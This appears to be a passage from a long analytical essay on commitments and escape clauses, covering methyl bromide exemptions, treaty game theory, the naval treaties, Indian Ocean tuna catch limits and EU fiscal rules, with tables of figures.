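| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes, rounded) | Share of 1991 level |
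|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |
| 2015 | 380 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The European Union ended its critical-use exemptions by the end of 2008, and the United States asked for none after 2016. By the early 2020s a few countries were still applying, and the exemptions totaled a few dozen tonnes a year.

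Much of the fall happened because growers switched to other fumigants, such as chloropicrin and 1,3-dichloropropene, and millers switched to sulfuryl fluoride or heat. The treaty's tests for an exemption included whether a feasible substitute existed, so each new substitute weakened the case for another exemption. California's strawberry growers were among the last American users, partly because state rules limited how much 1,3-dichloropropene they could apply in any one area. But European growers of the same crops gave up methyl bromide eight years earlier, so the pace also depended on how hard governments pushed growers to switch.

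Governments had to prove their case again at each yearly review, and the committee could compare it with field trials and with what growers elsewhere were doing. The need could therefore be at least partly checked, unlike the need in the model by Amador and colleagues. A second exemption in the same treaty suggests that this checking mattered. Under quarantine and pre-shipment rules, countries may use unlimited methyl bromide to treat traded goods against pests, without a committee approving the amounts. That use stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses almost disappeared. The comparison is imperfect, because importing countries often require the treatment and some pests have no approved alternative.

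The review was weakest in the case with the highest stakes, that of the United States, which got nearly all it had asked for in 2005. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' decisions on critical uses were not enforceable as American law. Applicants had to apply and look for alternatives, but they did not have to pay a fee or compensation of the kind that trade agreements require. As the tonnage shrank, fewer growers had a reason to lobby for more, which made later cuts easier. That cannot explain the first large cuts, which came while thousands of tonnes were still at stake.

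## The view that a limit holds only while keeping it pays

Exemption requests for methyl bromide fell as growers found substitutes, so a sceptic could say that the exemptions shrank because complying with the ban had become cheap. On this third view, a request for an exception is a sign that someone no longer gains from keeping the limit.

Scholars have applied the idea mainly to treaties, because no court or police force can make a sovereign state keep one. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that governments usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to make cooperation serve those interests. A treaty that does this without an outside enforcer is called self-enforcing. According to Barrett, a few environmental treaties succeed and most barely change what states do.

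### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose two countries decide every year whether to keep a shared limit. If both keep it, each gains *R* = 3 that year, and if both break it, each gains *P* = 1. A country that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gains *T* = 5, and the other gains nothing. In a single year, each country does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

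Later years can hold them back. Suppose that after one breach the other country never keeps the limit again, a response that game theorists call the grim strategy. Let *w* be the weight a country gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. A country that always keeps the limit gets

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* ÷ (1 − *w*)

A country that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* in every year after that:

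*T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Keeping the limit is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With these figures, the threshold for *w* is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A country with a *w* of 0.8 gets 15 in total from keeping the limit and 9 from breaking it.

If breaking first gives a decisive lead worth 20, the minimum *w* rises to 17 ÷ 19, or about 0.89. The same country, with the same patience, would now get 24 from breaking the limit and still only 15 from keeping it. If the leader also keeps gaining 3 or more a year after the other side retaliates, no *w* below 1 is high enough. Anthropic made a similar collective-action argument when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

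The parties in this example respond to a change in the gain from breaking the limit, rather than changing their minds as people with present bias do. Doubt can have the same effect as a larger gain, because a country that suspects the other side is about to leave gives less weight to future cooperation.

### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states mostly comply with their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. The group attributed violations to vague wording, lack of capacity and social or economic changes beyond a government's control, and recommended help and consultation over penalties.

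In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared the problem to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Likewise, governments that can't or won't punish each other may agree only to limits that are easy to keep.

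Downs and his colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37%, with future gains discounted at 5% a period.

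They find many shallow treaties. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, but let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building and left room for more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, let each side's total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Where rules became stricter, as in world trade and European integration, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time.

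The START treaty is a problem for this argument because it cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and his colleagues answer that the cuts would have to be measured against how the Soviet system would have behaved, and that system no longer existed. They may be right, but their answer shows how hard the theory is to test. Anyone can say after the fact that a limit held because keeping it was in the parties' interest, or failed because it wasn't. The three concede that what governments gain from a treaty is hard to measure, and that ideas, prices and new technology have done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

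They also take a less favorable view of escape clauses than Rosendorff and Milner do. In their account, political leaders keep the penalties for trade violations high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when an industry will reward them well for it. This arrangement benefits the leaders at consumers' expense.

### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1939

The naval treaties between the world wars are a better test because they required a good deal of their parties. In the Washington treaty of February 1922 (reproduced in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy abandoned their battleship programmes and, apart from a few named ships, agreed to start no new battleships for ten years. Replacement fleets could total 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain,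 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

Most of the treaty's signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to a US Navy history, and politicians got the savings they had hoped for. But the parties also cheated. Downs and colleagues report that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit for such conversions was 33,000, that Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% heavier than announced, and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

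Any party could end the treaty for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Japan's Foreign Office said in a statement in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, that new warships and aircraft had left Japan insecure under unequal limits, and it asked for one common upper limit. The other powers refused, and Japan walked out of the conference on a new treaty in January 1936.

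The United States, Britain and France went on without it. Their treaty of March 1936 set no limit on total tonnage, because, as the American delegate Norman Davis (1936) told the Senate, the governments could not agree on one. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship and required four months' notice before a country laid a keel. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the text, which has two provisions for loosening the limits:

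- The largest gun would shrink to 14 inches, but only if all five powers from 1922 agreed by 1 April 1937. Otherwise it would stay at 16.
- Under Article 25, the "escalator clause", if a country outside the treaty authorised or built an oversized ship, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to state the size of the departure and its reasons, consult the others and wait three months.

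Japan decided the first matter by declining the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, as the British Foreign Secretary told Parliament in Hansard (1937). It had told Britain in January that it opposed limits on the quality of ships without limits on their quantity, according to Cordell Hull (1937), the US Secretary of State. The limit stayed at 16 inches, and nobody had to argue about evidence, because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline.

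Article 25 was harder to apply because it depended on what Japan was building, and Japan kept that secret. In February 1938 Japan refused to answer when Britain, France and the United States asked about its plans. On 8 March Hull (1938) admitted in a telegram that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He still wanted to use Article 25, with no new upper limit on ships or guns. He thought that Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance, was legally safer, although its wording allowed a country to change only its yearly building programme.

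A few days later Hull proposed that the governments get round the gap by saying Japan's silence left them no choice but to believe the reports of oversized ships. He added that the United States might act alone if the others dragged out the talks. Britain and the United States gave notice around the start of April. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

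At the consultation on 12 April, the French warned that European navies would build without restraint if the parties set no new ceiling. According to the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. On 30 June, three months after the notices, the three governments signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said that for the present it would build nothing over 40,000 tons.

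| | 1922 | 1936 | After June 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total battleship tonnage | Limit for each country | No limit | No limit |
| Largest battleship (tons) | 35,000 | 35,000 | 45,000 |
| Largest battleship gun (inches) | 16 | 14 if all five powers agreed, otherwise 16 | 16 |
| Japan bound? | Yes, until the end of 1936 | No | No |

The suspicions about Japan were correct. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship carried 18-inch guns and weighed nearly twice the announced figure. Britain suspended the 1936 treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany.

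These events mostly fit the self-enforcement view. Japan left when it no longer valued the bargain, and the others loosened their limits because of a navy the treaty didn't cover. Hull wanted to be free of the limit before he had the evidence the clause required, and the parties let him treat Japan's silence as proof. The clause still affected how they loosened the limit. The United States had asked for no ceiling but accepted one after three months of talks that the treaty required.

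### Kyoto and the warhead caps

Canada took a simpler route and withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. It had promised to bring its emissions for 2008 to 2012 down to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25% above that level, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the period ended.

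Barrett had explained beforehand why the treaty's penalty would deter nobody. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too many was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next limit, so it could ask for one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to join. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward. Other members could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but that would change permit prices and hurt some countries that had complied.

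New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, ended with a refusal to renew it. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists the caps for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. The treaty took effect in 2011, and the two governments extended it in 2021 for the five years it allowed. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the caps.

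In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year. President Trump made no formal response, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. He wanted a better deal that included China, which refused to negotiate because it had about 600 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each for Russia and the US. He had also called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

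Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found that no agreed limits had replaced the treaty and that Moscow and Washington were not discussing any. The American complaint about China resembles the one about Japan in 1938, since in both cases a country outside the treaty made restraint less attractive to a country inside it. New START had no escalator clause to let the parties raise the caps by a stated amount while keeping the rest of the treaty.

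### Changing what pays

Defenders of institutions reply that inspection, trade measures and reputation can change the payoffs. Under the repeated-game condition with the original figures, a breach that goes unnoticed for two years instead of one raises the bar from 0.5 to about 0.71, because the violator collects the larger gain twice. Faster inspection lowers it again. If other countries cut off trade with a violator, reducing its payoff by 4 a year from the year after the breach, the bar for a lead worth 20 falls from 0.89 to about 0.74. That is below the 0.8 of the country in the example, which would now keep the limit.

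Inspection helps only if somebody acts on the result. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal amount. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector in port could check. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day.

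Reputation is the least certain of the three. A government that breaks a treaty may lose other governments' trust in the next negotiation, but they have less to hold against it if it leaves lawfully. When Japan gave notice in 1934, Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret and acknowledged that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty.

The strongest example for the reply is the Montreal Protocol, which Barrett contrasts with Kyoto. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Rich members also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had planned to make more of the chemicals, but it joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and payments were on offer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement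 Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Scholars disagree about how much the treaty achieved. In 1996 Downs and his colleagues listed it among the shallow treaties, citing an earlier paper by Barrett, which found that it might not have improved much on what countries would have done anyway. In 2008 Barrett judged that the treaty had made a huge difference, though he granted that conditions were unusually favourable, because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. Both judgements could be right if the first cuts required little of rich producers and the trade rules mattered more for countries like India.

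The threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett doubts that a climate treaty could easily copy this. Governments would struggle to work out the emissions behind each imported product, and a blunt tariff severe enough to force countries to join might start a trade war. He recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best.

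## How often fishery limits are set or fished above the rule

The naval treaties, Kyoto and New START are well known partly because their limits failed, so they can't show how often limits fail. Fisheries allow something closer to a count, because every year scientists recommend catches for many stocks, governments adopt limits, and fleets report their landings. A limit can fail because governments set it above the scientists' figure or because fleets catch more than it allows. Studies of European quotas measure the first kind of failure, and the Indian Ocean's skipjack fishery is an example of the second.

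### European quotas and scientific advice

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science body, advises governments on catch limits for most stocks in the north-east Atlantic. EU fisheries ministers then negotiate the limits, usually late in the year. *Fisheries Mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) compared the advice with the limits for 1987 to 2011. Ministers set limits above the advice in 68% of decisions, by about a third on average. The paper's simulations suggested that such increases greatly raise the chance of a stock collapsing within 40 years.

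*Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) covers 2001 to 2015, when ministers set on average about seven limits in ten above the advice. That share fell during the period, but the average excess stayed at about 20%. Denmark and the United Kingdom gained the most extra tonnage, while Spain and Portugal gained the most in proportion to their quotas. Both studies cover 2001 to 2011, so they agree partly because they count the same decisions.

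For most of these stocks, ministers had never promised to adopt the scientists' figure, so a quota above it broke no commitment. The 2009 cod quota in the Barents Sea was different because Norway and Russia exceeded a formula they had agreed to in advance. The European percentages therefore measure how often ministers depart from scientific advice, which is probably more often than they depart from rules they have signed.

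Advice can also be wrong. Froese, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Failure of European Fisheries Management* (Science), judge that about 70% of 68 commercial stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, shrunken or collapsed. They partly blame ministers and partly the advice, which they consider too generous for some stocks. If they are right, a count of quotas above advice may miss some that are too high. They want an independent institution to take over from the politicians, much as governments have handed interest rates to central banks.

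### Mackerel, cod and Baltic herring

Two of the limits for 2026 were large cuts but still departed far from the advice. For north-east Atlantic mackerel, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than the 576,958 tonnes it had advised for 2025. In December 2025 Norway, the United Kingdom, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on 299,010 tonnes, which is 71% above the advice for 2026 but 48% below the advice for 2025. The EU, which also fishes the stock, was not part of the deal.

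ICES advised catching no cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters. The cod belong to three groups that mix for part of the year, and the southern group was in the worst condition. The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom instead cut the limit by 44%, to about 14,000 tonnes. Fishers who target haddock and whiting catch cod in the same nets, so a zero limit would also have threatened those fisheries. Because the advised catch was zero, the excess cannot be expressed as a percentage, so an average of percentage excesses has to leave this case out or treat it by some convention, although it may be the most serious kind of departure from advice.

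The EU's 2016 plan for Baltic fisheries required ministers to set quotas so that a stock had less than a 5% chance of falling below the level at which it may stop reproducing normally. In 2023, forecasts put the risk for two herring stocks above 5%, and the European Commission proposed ending targeted fishing for both. Ministers instead set 2024 quotas of 40,368 tonnes for the central Baltic stock and 55,000 tonnes for the Gulf of Bothnia stock.

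In November 2023, the month after that decision, the Commission proposed deleting the 5% safeguard from the Baltic plan, along with the matching clauses in the plans for the North Sea and western waters. It argued that the safeguard could force closures with severe effects on fishing communities, and that other parts of the plans already required action when a stock was weak. The argument has some merit, because a fixed 5% threshold leaves no room between a normal quota and a closed fishery. But the EU had written the safeguard for stocks in trouble, and the Commission proposed removing it the first time it would have closed a major fishery.

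### Skipjack in the Indian Ocean

The members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) agreed in 2016 on a harvest control rule for skipjack, and their scientists calculated the limits from it, so the members did not argue over the number in the same way. The limit was 470,029 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020, 513,572 for 2021 to 2023 and 628,606 for 2024 to 2026.

IOTC's *Executive Summary* (2025) on the stock gives the numbers behind the last figure. The 2023 assessment estimated 1,142,919 tonnes of mature fish, or 53% of what the sea would hold without fishing. This was above the 40% mark, so the full target rate of 0.55 applied. Multiplying the stock by that rate gives 628,605 tonnes, one tonne below the adopted limit because of rounding.

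But the fleets caught far more than the limit in the first six years. The catches below come from IOTC's *Review of Indian Ocean Skipjack Tuna Statistical Data* (2026).

| Year | Limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch compared with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 470,029 | 618,246 | 31.5% above |
| 2019 | 470,029 | 575,912 | 22.5% above |
| 2020 | 470,029 | 558,255 | 18.8% above |
| 2021 | 513,572 | 631,669 | 23.0% above |
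| 2022 | 513,572 | 674,997 | 31.4% above |
| 2023 | 513,572 | 690,860 | 34.5% above |
| 2024 | 628,606 | 623,759 | 0.8% below |

The excess over six years adds up to about 800,000 tonnes, more than a full year's limit.

The figures published at the time were lower. SeafoodSource, a trade news site, reported catches of 609,179 tonnes for 2018 and 547,248 for 2019, 30% and 16% above the limit. Countries have since revised their statistics. Indonesia re-estimated its catches back to the 1950s, and Spain changed its 2018 figures for purse seiners, large boats that encircle schools of fish with a net. Seven years after the 2019 catch, these revisions have raised that year's excess by about six percentage points.

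Fishing above the limit did not shrink the stock. Catch rates in the Maldivian pole-and-line fishery rose by 75% between 2019 and 2022. IOTC's scientists attribute this to an unusually large number of young fish, which they link to a productive phase in the ocean. Their climate models predicted that this phase would end by the start of 2024, so they warned the commission to keep catches within the limit from then on. Their estimates of the stock ranged from 35% to 78% of its unfished level, so it may have been below target even in the productive years.

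### Two figures for the 2024 catch

Two papers prepared for IOTC meetings within weeks of each other give 2024 skipjack catches that differ by 140,000 tonnes, one above the limit and the other below it. Merino, in *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances for the skipjack tuna Management Procedure*, written for a meeting in late October 2025, gives 764,521 tonnes, which would be a record and 21.6% above the limit. He calculates that catches had exceeded the limit by 26.2% on average since 2018. The commission's secretariat, in *Catch Limits for Indian Ocean Tropical Tunas* (2025), gives 624,609 tonnes as of November, about 4,000 below the limit.

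The likely explanation is a late correction from Indonesia, the region's largest skipjack fishing country. Indonesia submitted new figures for 2023 on 31 July and for 2024 on 19 October, according to IOTC (2025), the report of the commission's working party on tropical tunas. The secretariat used provisional estimates until it could check the new figures. IOTC's list of meeting documents shows that the secretariat posted other data files for the meeting between 10 and 13 October, so Merino was probably working with data from before the correction. On 21 October the secretariat issued *Update on the Statistics for Indian Ocean Tropical Tuna Fisheries, 1950-2024* (2025), which includes Indonesia's new figures and puts the 2024 skipjack catch at about 625,000 tonnes.

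The secretariat published the size of the correction only for bigeye tuna, so Indonesia's part in the skipjack change is an inference, but the numbers support it. Indonesia's 2024 skipjack catch is now listed as 144,325 tonnes. If the whole gap of 139,912 tonnes came from Indonesia, the earlier data showed about twice its actual catch. The other corrections made at the time were minor.

The scientists who received Merino's paper did not adopt its 2024 figure. IOTC (2025), the report of the working party on methods, records that the 2024 catch was within the limit but that catches in each of the previous five years exceeded it. By June 2026, small changes from Seychelles and India had brought the 2024 total to 623,759 tonnes.

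Merino's average excess of 26.2% is therefore too high. Using his 2024 catch in the last row of the table above reproduces that figure, and the newer catch lowers it to 23.0%. The average excess for 2018 to 2023 alone is 27.0%.

The fleets came under the limit in 2024 mainly because the rule had raised it by 22% from the 2023 level. The 2024 catch would have exceeded the old limit by 21%. The catch also fell by about 67,000 tonnes. Most of that drop came from pole-and-line boats, nearly all of them Maldivian, whose catch went from 136,172 tonnes to 86,874. The commission's members had still not agreed on how much each could catch.

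### A limit that belonged to nobody

IOTC's *Resolution 21/03 on Harvest Control Rules for Skipjack Tuna*, which updated the 2016 rule, sets out what members should do until they have agreed on national shares. While the stock is at 40% or above, members are to keep their combined catch at or below the overall limit. Each member with a significant catch must make a proportional cut only if the stock falls below 40%. The stock stayed above 40%, so no country had an individual limit to exceed.

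This is the repeated game described earlier, with many more players. Suppose a country catches 5% of the total. If it cuts its catch by a fifth to help keep the total within the limit, it loses the full value of that fish, but the total falls by only 1%. If it doesn't cut, nobody can accuse it of exceeding its share, because it has no assigned share.

The members knew that the 2018 catch was 30% above the limit, because Resolution 21/03 records it. But the resolution provides only that the commission "may consider" measures to enforce the limit by 2022. When members met in 2023, they took no action to reduce catches, according to *Some Hits Some Misses for Indian Ocean Tuna Resources* (2023) by the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), a conservation group that works with tuna companies. ISSF noted that the region's total catch of tropical tunas had risen by 26 to 30% since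 2014 and 2015.

For more than 15 years, the members have tried to agree on permanent shares. The report of the commission's annual meeting in May (IOTC 2026) lists their remaining disagreements. Countries with long fishing histories want shares based on past catches, while many coastal and developing states want the size of their waters and their plans for future fleets to count. Members also disagree about who should get credit for past catches and how to treat small-scale fisheries. Some have proposed ending the talks.

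### What the 2024 and 2025 resolutions changed

In 2024 the members replaced the rule with a management procedure, which also fixes the data and calculations in advance. It estimates the stock from catch rates in two fisheries, the EU's purse seiners and the Maldivian pole-and-line boats, instead of from a full stock assessment. The commission must adopt the resulting limit unless its scientists find exceptional circumstances that call for something else. The members also required themselves to develop, by 2026, a mechanism to keep catches within the limit.

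They produced that mechanism in 2025, in IOTC's *Resolution 25/03 on Establishing Catch Limits for Skipjack Tuna*. It gives nine members individual limits, based on their average catches from 2021 to 2023, when the fleets as a whole were well over the limit. The secretariat's comparison covers the seven that still have one:

| Fleet | 2024 catch (tonnes) | Annual limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 144,325 | 138,000 |
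| European Union | 106,912 | 125,000 |
| Maldives | 80,293 | 121,000 |
| Seychelles | 77,883 | 76,725 |
| Iran | 69,510 | 68,000 |
| Sri Lanka | 48,713 | 38,000 |
| Mauritius | 16,990 | 13,908 |

Members that are over their limits can phase in the cuts in three equal steps, ending in 2028. Starting with 2026 catches, a country that exceeds its limit loses the same tonnage from its limit two years later, or 125% of the excess if it overfishes two years in a row. The commission already makes such deductions for yellowfin tuna. China's yellowfin allocation is 10,557 tonnes, but deductions for earlier overfishing reduced its 2025 limit to minus 2,423 tonnes.

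The other two members, India and Korea, objected to the resolution, and so did Somalia. Under the commission's treaty, objecting frees them from the resolution, just as it freed whaling countries from a quota. The resolution discourages objections by barring members with limits from making new vessel charter agreements with countries that object. If the objecting countries' catches add up to 10% or more of the total limit, the resolution applies only in 2026, even for members that did not object, and members must review it. The limits it had given India and Korea come to 5.6% of the total.

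The total catch can exceed the overall limit even if fleets keep to their individual limits. If the seven fleets in the table all caught their full limits, they would land 580,633 tonnes. Adding the 79,983 tonnes that the remaining fleets caught in 2024 gives 660,616 tonnes, 5% above the overall limit. This already happened with bigeye tuna in 2024. The main bigeye fleets caught 1,559 tonnes less than their combined limits, but the smaller fleets reported 15,269 tonnes, which put the total catch 8% above the overall limit. Part of that increase was better reporting, as Somalia submitted catch data for its coastal fisheries for the first time.

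The new procedure first ran in October 2025 and gave a skipjack limit of 528,130 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. The members had restricted cuts to 10% at a time, so the scientists recommended 565,745 tonnes instead. The members had agreed on this restriction in advance, as they had with the earlier rule. Such restrictions can also hold a limit down. The bigeye procedure gave 175,005 tonnes for 2026 to 2028, but a 15% restriction on increases kept the limit at 92,670 tonnes.

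To stay within the new skipjack limit, the fleets will have to catch about 9% less in 2027 than they did in 2024. There is already some pressure to loosen the limit. In the 2025 resolution, members asked the scientists to consider whether the procedure "might be overly conservative", but also expressed concern about catches above the limit. At the May 2026 meeting, Mauritius proposed replacing the country limits, and members did not adopt the proposal. According to the meeting's report, there was no scientific basis for pausing the procedure. In *IOTC Advances Several Monitoring and Bycatch Priorities While Tuna Conservation Challenges Remain*, ISSF welcomed the members' decision not to adopt a skipjack measure that was inconsistent with the procedure.

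The commission may depart from the procedure in exceptional circumstances, and the scientists count a catch above the limit as one. Fleets could exploit this escape clause, since overfishing could give members a reason to reconsider the limit they had exceeded. When the scientists considered the bigeye overcatch in 2025, they found no reason to change the limit and told the commission to enforce it.

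### Yellowfin tuna

At the same May 2026 meeting, members adopted a new yellowfin limit by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Their scientists had estimated the largest sustainable catch at 421,000 tonnes, with a range of 416,000 to 430,000. The national limits add up to 436,867 tonnes, which is nearly 4% above the estimate and above the top of the range. But fleets caught 489,742 tonnes in 2024, so the catch will fall by 11% from that level if every country keeps to its limit.

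A study like those of the European quotas would count this decision as a limit set above advice, while one that compared limits with the previous catch would count it as a cut. Both would be correct, but neither would show that members broke a rule, because they have not yet agreed on a management procedure for yellowfin.

Supporters of the new limit also hoped it would bring all the fleets under one measure. Because of past objections, India is still bound by the 2018 version of the yellowfin rules, and Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia by the 2019 version. Members can object to the new resolution too. They asked the scientists to work out, for the 2027 meeting, what would happen to the stock if the fleets caught more than 421,000 tonnes.

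## Whether exceptions follow new facts or pressure

Counting how often ministers set catch limits above scientific advice does not explain why they do it. The commitment view, that limits fail because governments reopen the choice, implies that governments will seek exceptions whenever a limit becomes burdensome and keep them afterwards. The flexibility view, that exceptions make limits workable, implies that governments will seek them mostly after serious shocks and return to the limit once the shock has passed.

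Two tests help to distinguish exceptions that follow new facts from those that follow pressure. The first is whether the people who wrote the limit named in advance the kind of event that later justified the exception. The second is whether the limit returned afterwards. Budget rules suit both tests because governments publish their deficits every year and some of the rules are decades old. But both tests can mislead. An escape clause can be worded broadly enough to cover almost any event, and a limit can formally return while spending stays at the level it reached under the exception.

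### France and Germany, 2003 to 2005

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits each government's deficit to 3% of GDP and its debt to 60%. A government whose deficit is too large enters an excessive deficit procedure, in which EU finance ministers can demand corrections and eventually impose fines if the country uses the euro. The original rules excused deficits caused by a severe downturn, which normally meant a fall in GDP of at least 2% in a year.

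In 2003 France and Germany had deficits of around 4%, and neither economy had shrunk by close to 2%. That November the European Commission proposed moving both countries to the next stage of the procedure. According to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* (2004), the proposal did not get a majority. The ministers instead welcomed the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3% in 2005, and suspended the procedures.

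The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the suspension because ministers had no right to suspend the procedure in that way. It dismissed as inadmissible the complaint that ministers had failed to act against the two countries, so nobody could make them vote for the next step. In December the European Commission (2004) concluded that both countries were on track and took no further action. Germany missed the 2005 date and got below 3% in 2006.

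This exception clearly fails the first test. The 3% ceiling returned, but governments had rewritten the rules around it. The European Parliament's *Strengthening of surveillance of budgetary positions*, a summary of the 2005 changes, lists longer deadlines for correcting a deficit and allowances for structural reforms. Any year of negative growth, or a long spell of very low growth, could now count as a severe downturn. The European Central Bank's *The reform of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005) reprints a statement in which the bank's Governing Council said it was seriously concerned about the changes.

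Supporters of the rewrite reasonably argued that the original ceiling ignored the economic cycle, so a government that obeyed it in a slump had to cut spending or raise taxes at the worst time. But governments acted on this argument only after the two largest members had broken the ceiling.

### How often EU governments keep to the numbers

The European Commission's Compliance Tracker scores each country every year on four rules, which cover the deficit, debt, the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle, and spending growth. A country passes the deficit rule if its deficit is no more than 3% of GDP, or exceeds that limit by at most half a percentage point for a single year.

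From 1998 to 2021, the 27 current EU members met the EU's fiscal rules slightly more than half the time, averaged across countries, years and rules. Countries with debts above 90% of GDP met them 33% of the time, compared with 67% for countries with debts below 60%. Some of these results are hypothetical, because the compilers also applied the rules to years before a country joined the EU or before a rule existed.

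Compliance with the 3% deficit ceiling rises in good years and falls in bad ones, because tax revenue does too. In 2007 more than 80% of members met the deficit and debt rules, while far fewer met the rules that adjust for the economic cycle. The financial crisis then pushed many members well over the ceiling.

From 2011 the Commission also treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed the adjusted-balance rule or the spending rule by no more than 0.5% of GDP. The average miss then settled at around 0.5%. Governments seem to have treated the tolerance as part of their budget, so this standing exception became part of the real limit.

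### The pandemic clause and its aftermath

In 2011 EU governments added a general escape clause to their fiscal rules, to be used in a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole Union. They first used it in March 2020. The pandemic easily passes the first test, because the clause already covered the kind of economic collapse that followed, and no government could have faked one to escape its limits.

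Ending the exception was harder. In 2021 the Commission said its main test for ending it would be whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level by the end of 2021, but the Commission kept the clause in force through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine.

Governments elsewhere also used escape clauses. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), counts an average of 1.6 active clauses a year in the 2010s, 52 in 2020, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Judging by these counts, most of the exceptions had ended by 2024.

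Countries broke their deficit limits more often after the 2020 shock than before it. From 2009 to 2019, about 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging ones exceeded their own deficit limits. In 2020 more than 80% of all countries with such limits did. In 2024 about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging ones still exceeded them, and the median excess was 2.0 to 2.5% of GDP. In a companion IMF study, *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that many governments extended their escape clauses for three or four years, even after the shock had subsided. Public debt was above the ceiling in most countries, by an average of 25 percentage points of GDP.

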